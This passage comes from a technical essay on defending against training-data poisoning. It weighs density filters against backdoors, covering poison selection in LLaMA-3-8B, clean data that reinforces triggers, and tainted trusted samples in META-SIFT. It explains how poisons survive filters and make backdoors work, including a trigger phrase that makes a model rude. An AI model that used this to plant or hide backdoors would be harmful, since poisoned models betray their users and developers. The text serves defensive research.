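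A filter should therefore leave few poisons as well as a low poisoning rate. If an attack needs *m* poisons and the filter keeps a share *s* of them at random, the attacker can compensate by inserting *m*/*s*. The attacker must insert ten times as many poisons if the filter removes 90% of them, and a hundred times as many if it removes 99%. That may be enough where poisons are hard to insert, but it may hardly matter if the attacker can upload any number of web pages.

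If a dataset grows tenfold while the number of poisons stays fixed, poisons become ten times rarer. A poison in a random batch is then more likely to be the only one there, which makes it easier for a batch filter to identify as isolated. But a filter that drops a fixed share of the data, as the 10% cut on CC3M does, also removes ten times as much clean data for each poison.

The harm that remains after filtering depends on which poisons survive as well as how many, because some sets work much better than others. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisons fixed in three backdoor settings with LLaMA-3-8B, and changed only which examples were poisoned. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Poisons can also affect how well other poisons work, so ranking them individually may not identify the most harmful set. The poisons that survive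 a density filter are those that look most like ordinary data or like one another, and whether they are the effective ones depends on the attack.

Clean examples can even help a backdoor work. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone, but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The paper explains this with a toy model. If every poisoned example is a cooking question that contains an odd phrase and has a rude answer, a model trained only on these could link rudeness to either the phrase or the topic of cooking. Adding ordinary cooking questions with polite answers teaches the model to be rude only when the phrase appears.

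This is a problem for any defence that relies on a lower poisoning rate to weaken the attack. A sparsity filter that removed half the poisons but kept thousands of ordinary cooking questions might still leave everything the model needs to learn the trigger. For the same reason, a developer cannot safely judge a suspicious group by fine-tuning a model on that group alone.

### How clean a trusted sample has to be

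A defender can tolerate even less poison when using the surviving data as a trusted sample for another defence. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that normally start with a clean sample, but gave them samples containing poisons. The table shows the results.

| Defence and measure | Poisons in the sample | Result with a clean sample | Result with the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
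| Frequency Detector, poisons caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, AUC for recognising backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU, attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net, accuracy with mislabelled training data | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single poisoned point made the Frequency Detector useless. Zeng and colleagues write in their summary that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison, but the table only partly supports this. Three defences failed at 1% or just below, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. MW-Net lost about nine percentage points of accuracy only at 20%, where it still did better than no defence (69.99%).

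If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a uniform random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no poison, and a sample of 1,000 has almost no chance. With *a* = 1 and isolated poisons, the chances in the worked example rise to 90% and 33%. Using density to draw a trusted sample is more promising than using it to clean the whole dataset, because a trusted sample can be small and need not include every rare kind of image. But such a sample would contain few examples from sparse regions, so a defence that used it to decide what clean data look like could reject rare clean examples.

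Choosing points from dense regions can also select more poisons than choosing at random. Zeng and colleagues tried to build clean samples from CIFAR-10 by taking the images with the lowest outlier scores in each class. Against one BadNets attack, taking the images closest to their class average in pixel space gave a sample that was 63% clean, compared with 66.7% for random selection. The same rule did better than random selection against label flips, with 92% clean compared with 83.3%. Against Narcissus, random selection gave a sample that was 90% clean, but choosing the images closest to a class centre reconstructed from the trained network gave only poisoned images.

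The Narcissus result is plausible because the attack's trigger strengthens features that the network already associates with the target class. The poisoned images may then look more typical of the class than clean ones, and a rule that keeps the most typical images would select them first.

Zeng and colleagues' own method searches for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has a high error on the other, without relying on typical images. It assumes that poisoning changes the relationship between images and labels. They report obtaining completely clean samples under many attacks. This assumption can also fail, for instance if an attacker selects real photographs as poisons and doesn't alter them.

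### What happens to rare clean data

Weighted draws with *a* = 1 leave about 95% of the 900 rare clean examples out of the training set, compared with 61% under uniform draws. This does little harm if other examples can replace them, as when the rare examples are blurred copies of common ones. But the model may have no other way to learn unusual kinds of input if the rare examples are the only ones of those kinds.

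The second case can be common because, as Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020, real data often have a long tail of many kinds of input that are each very rare. If a kind makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, a training set of 10,000 examples will contain about one example of it. Getting that kind wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but hundreds of such kinds together can make up a substantial part of the inputs a deployed model receives. To do well on them, the model has to learn from single examples, even though it cannot distinguish a valuable one from noise.

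In the worked example, suppose that each rare clean example is the only one of its kind and that the model gets a kind right only if it was trained on it. Rare kinds make up about 9% of clean inputs. Leaving some of them out of training would lower accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points with uniform draws and about 8.6 with density weighting (*a* = 1), a difference of about three points in this extreme case. With *a* = −1, the loss would fall to less than one point, but isolated poisons would make up more than 5% of the draws.

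Measured accuracy losses are harder to interpret because filters differ in how much data they remove and how they define sparsity. Even for a single filter, EPIC, the loss when models were trained from scratch was twice as large in the closest re-test as in the original test. In Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' test, EPIC removed the rarest legitimate images about as often as it removed poisons, which is a more direct sign of harm to small groups.

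This kind of harm is easy to miss in overall accuracy. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the test data and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 40% after filtering. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which a developer might accept in order to remove a backdoor. But the filter has harmed people in that group about as much as a successful subpopulation attack would. A developer can detect the loss by measuring accuracy separately for each group, but only if they know which groups to look for and have enough test examples from them.
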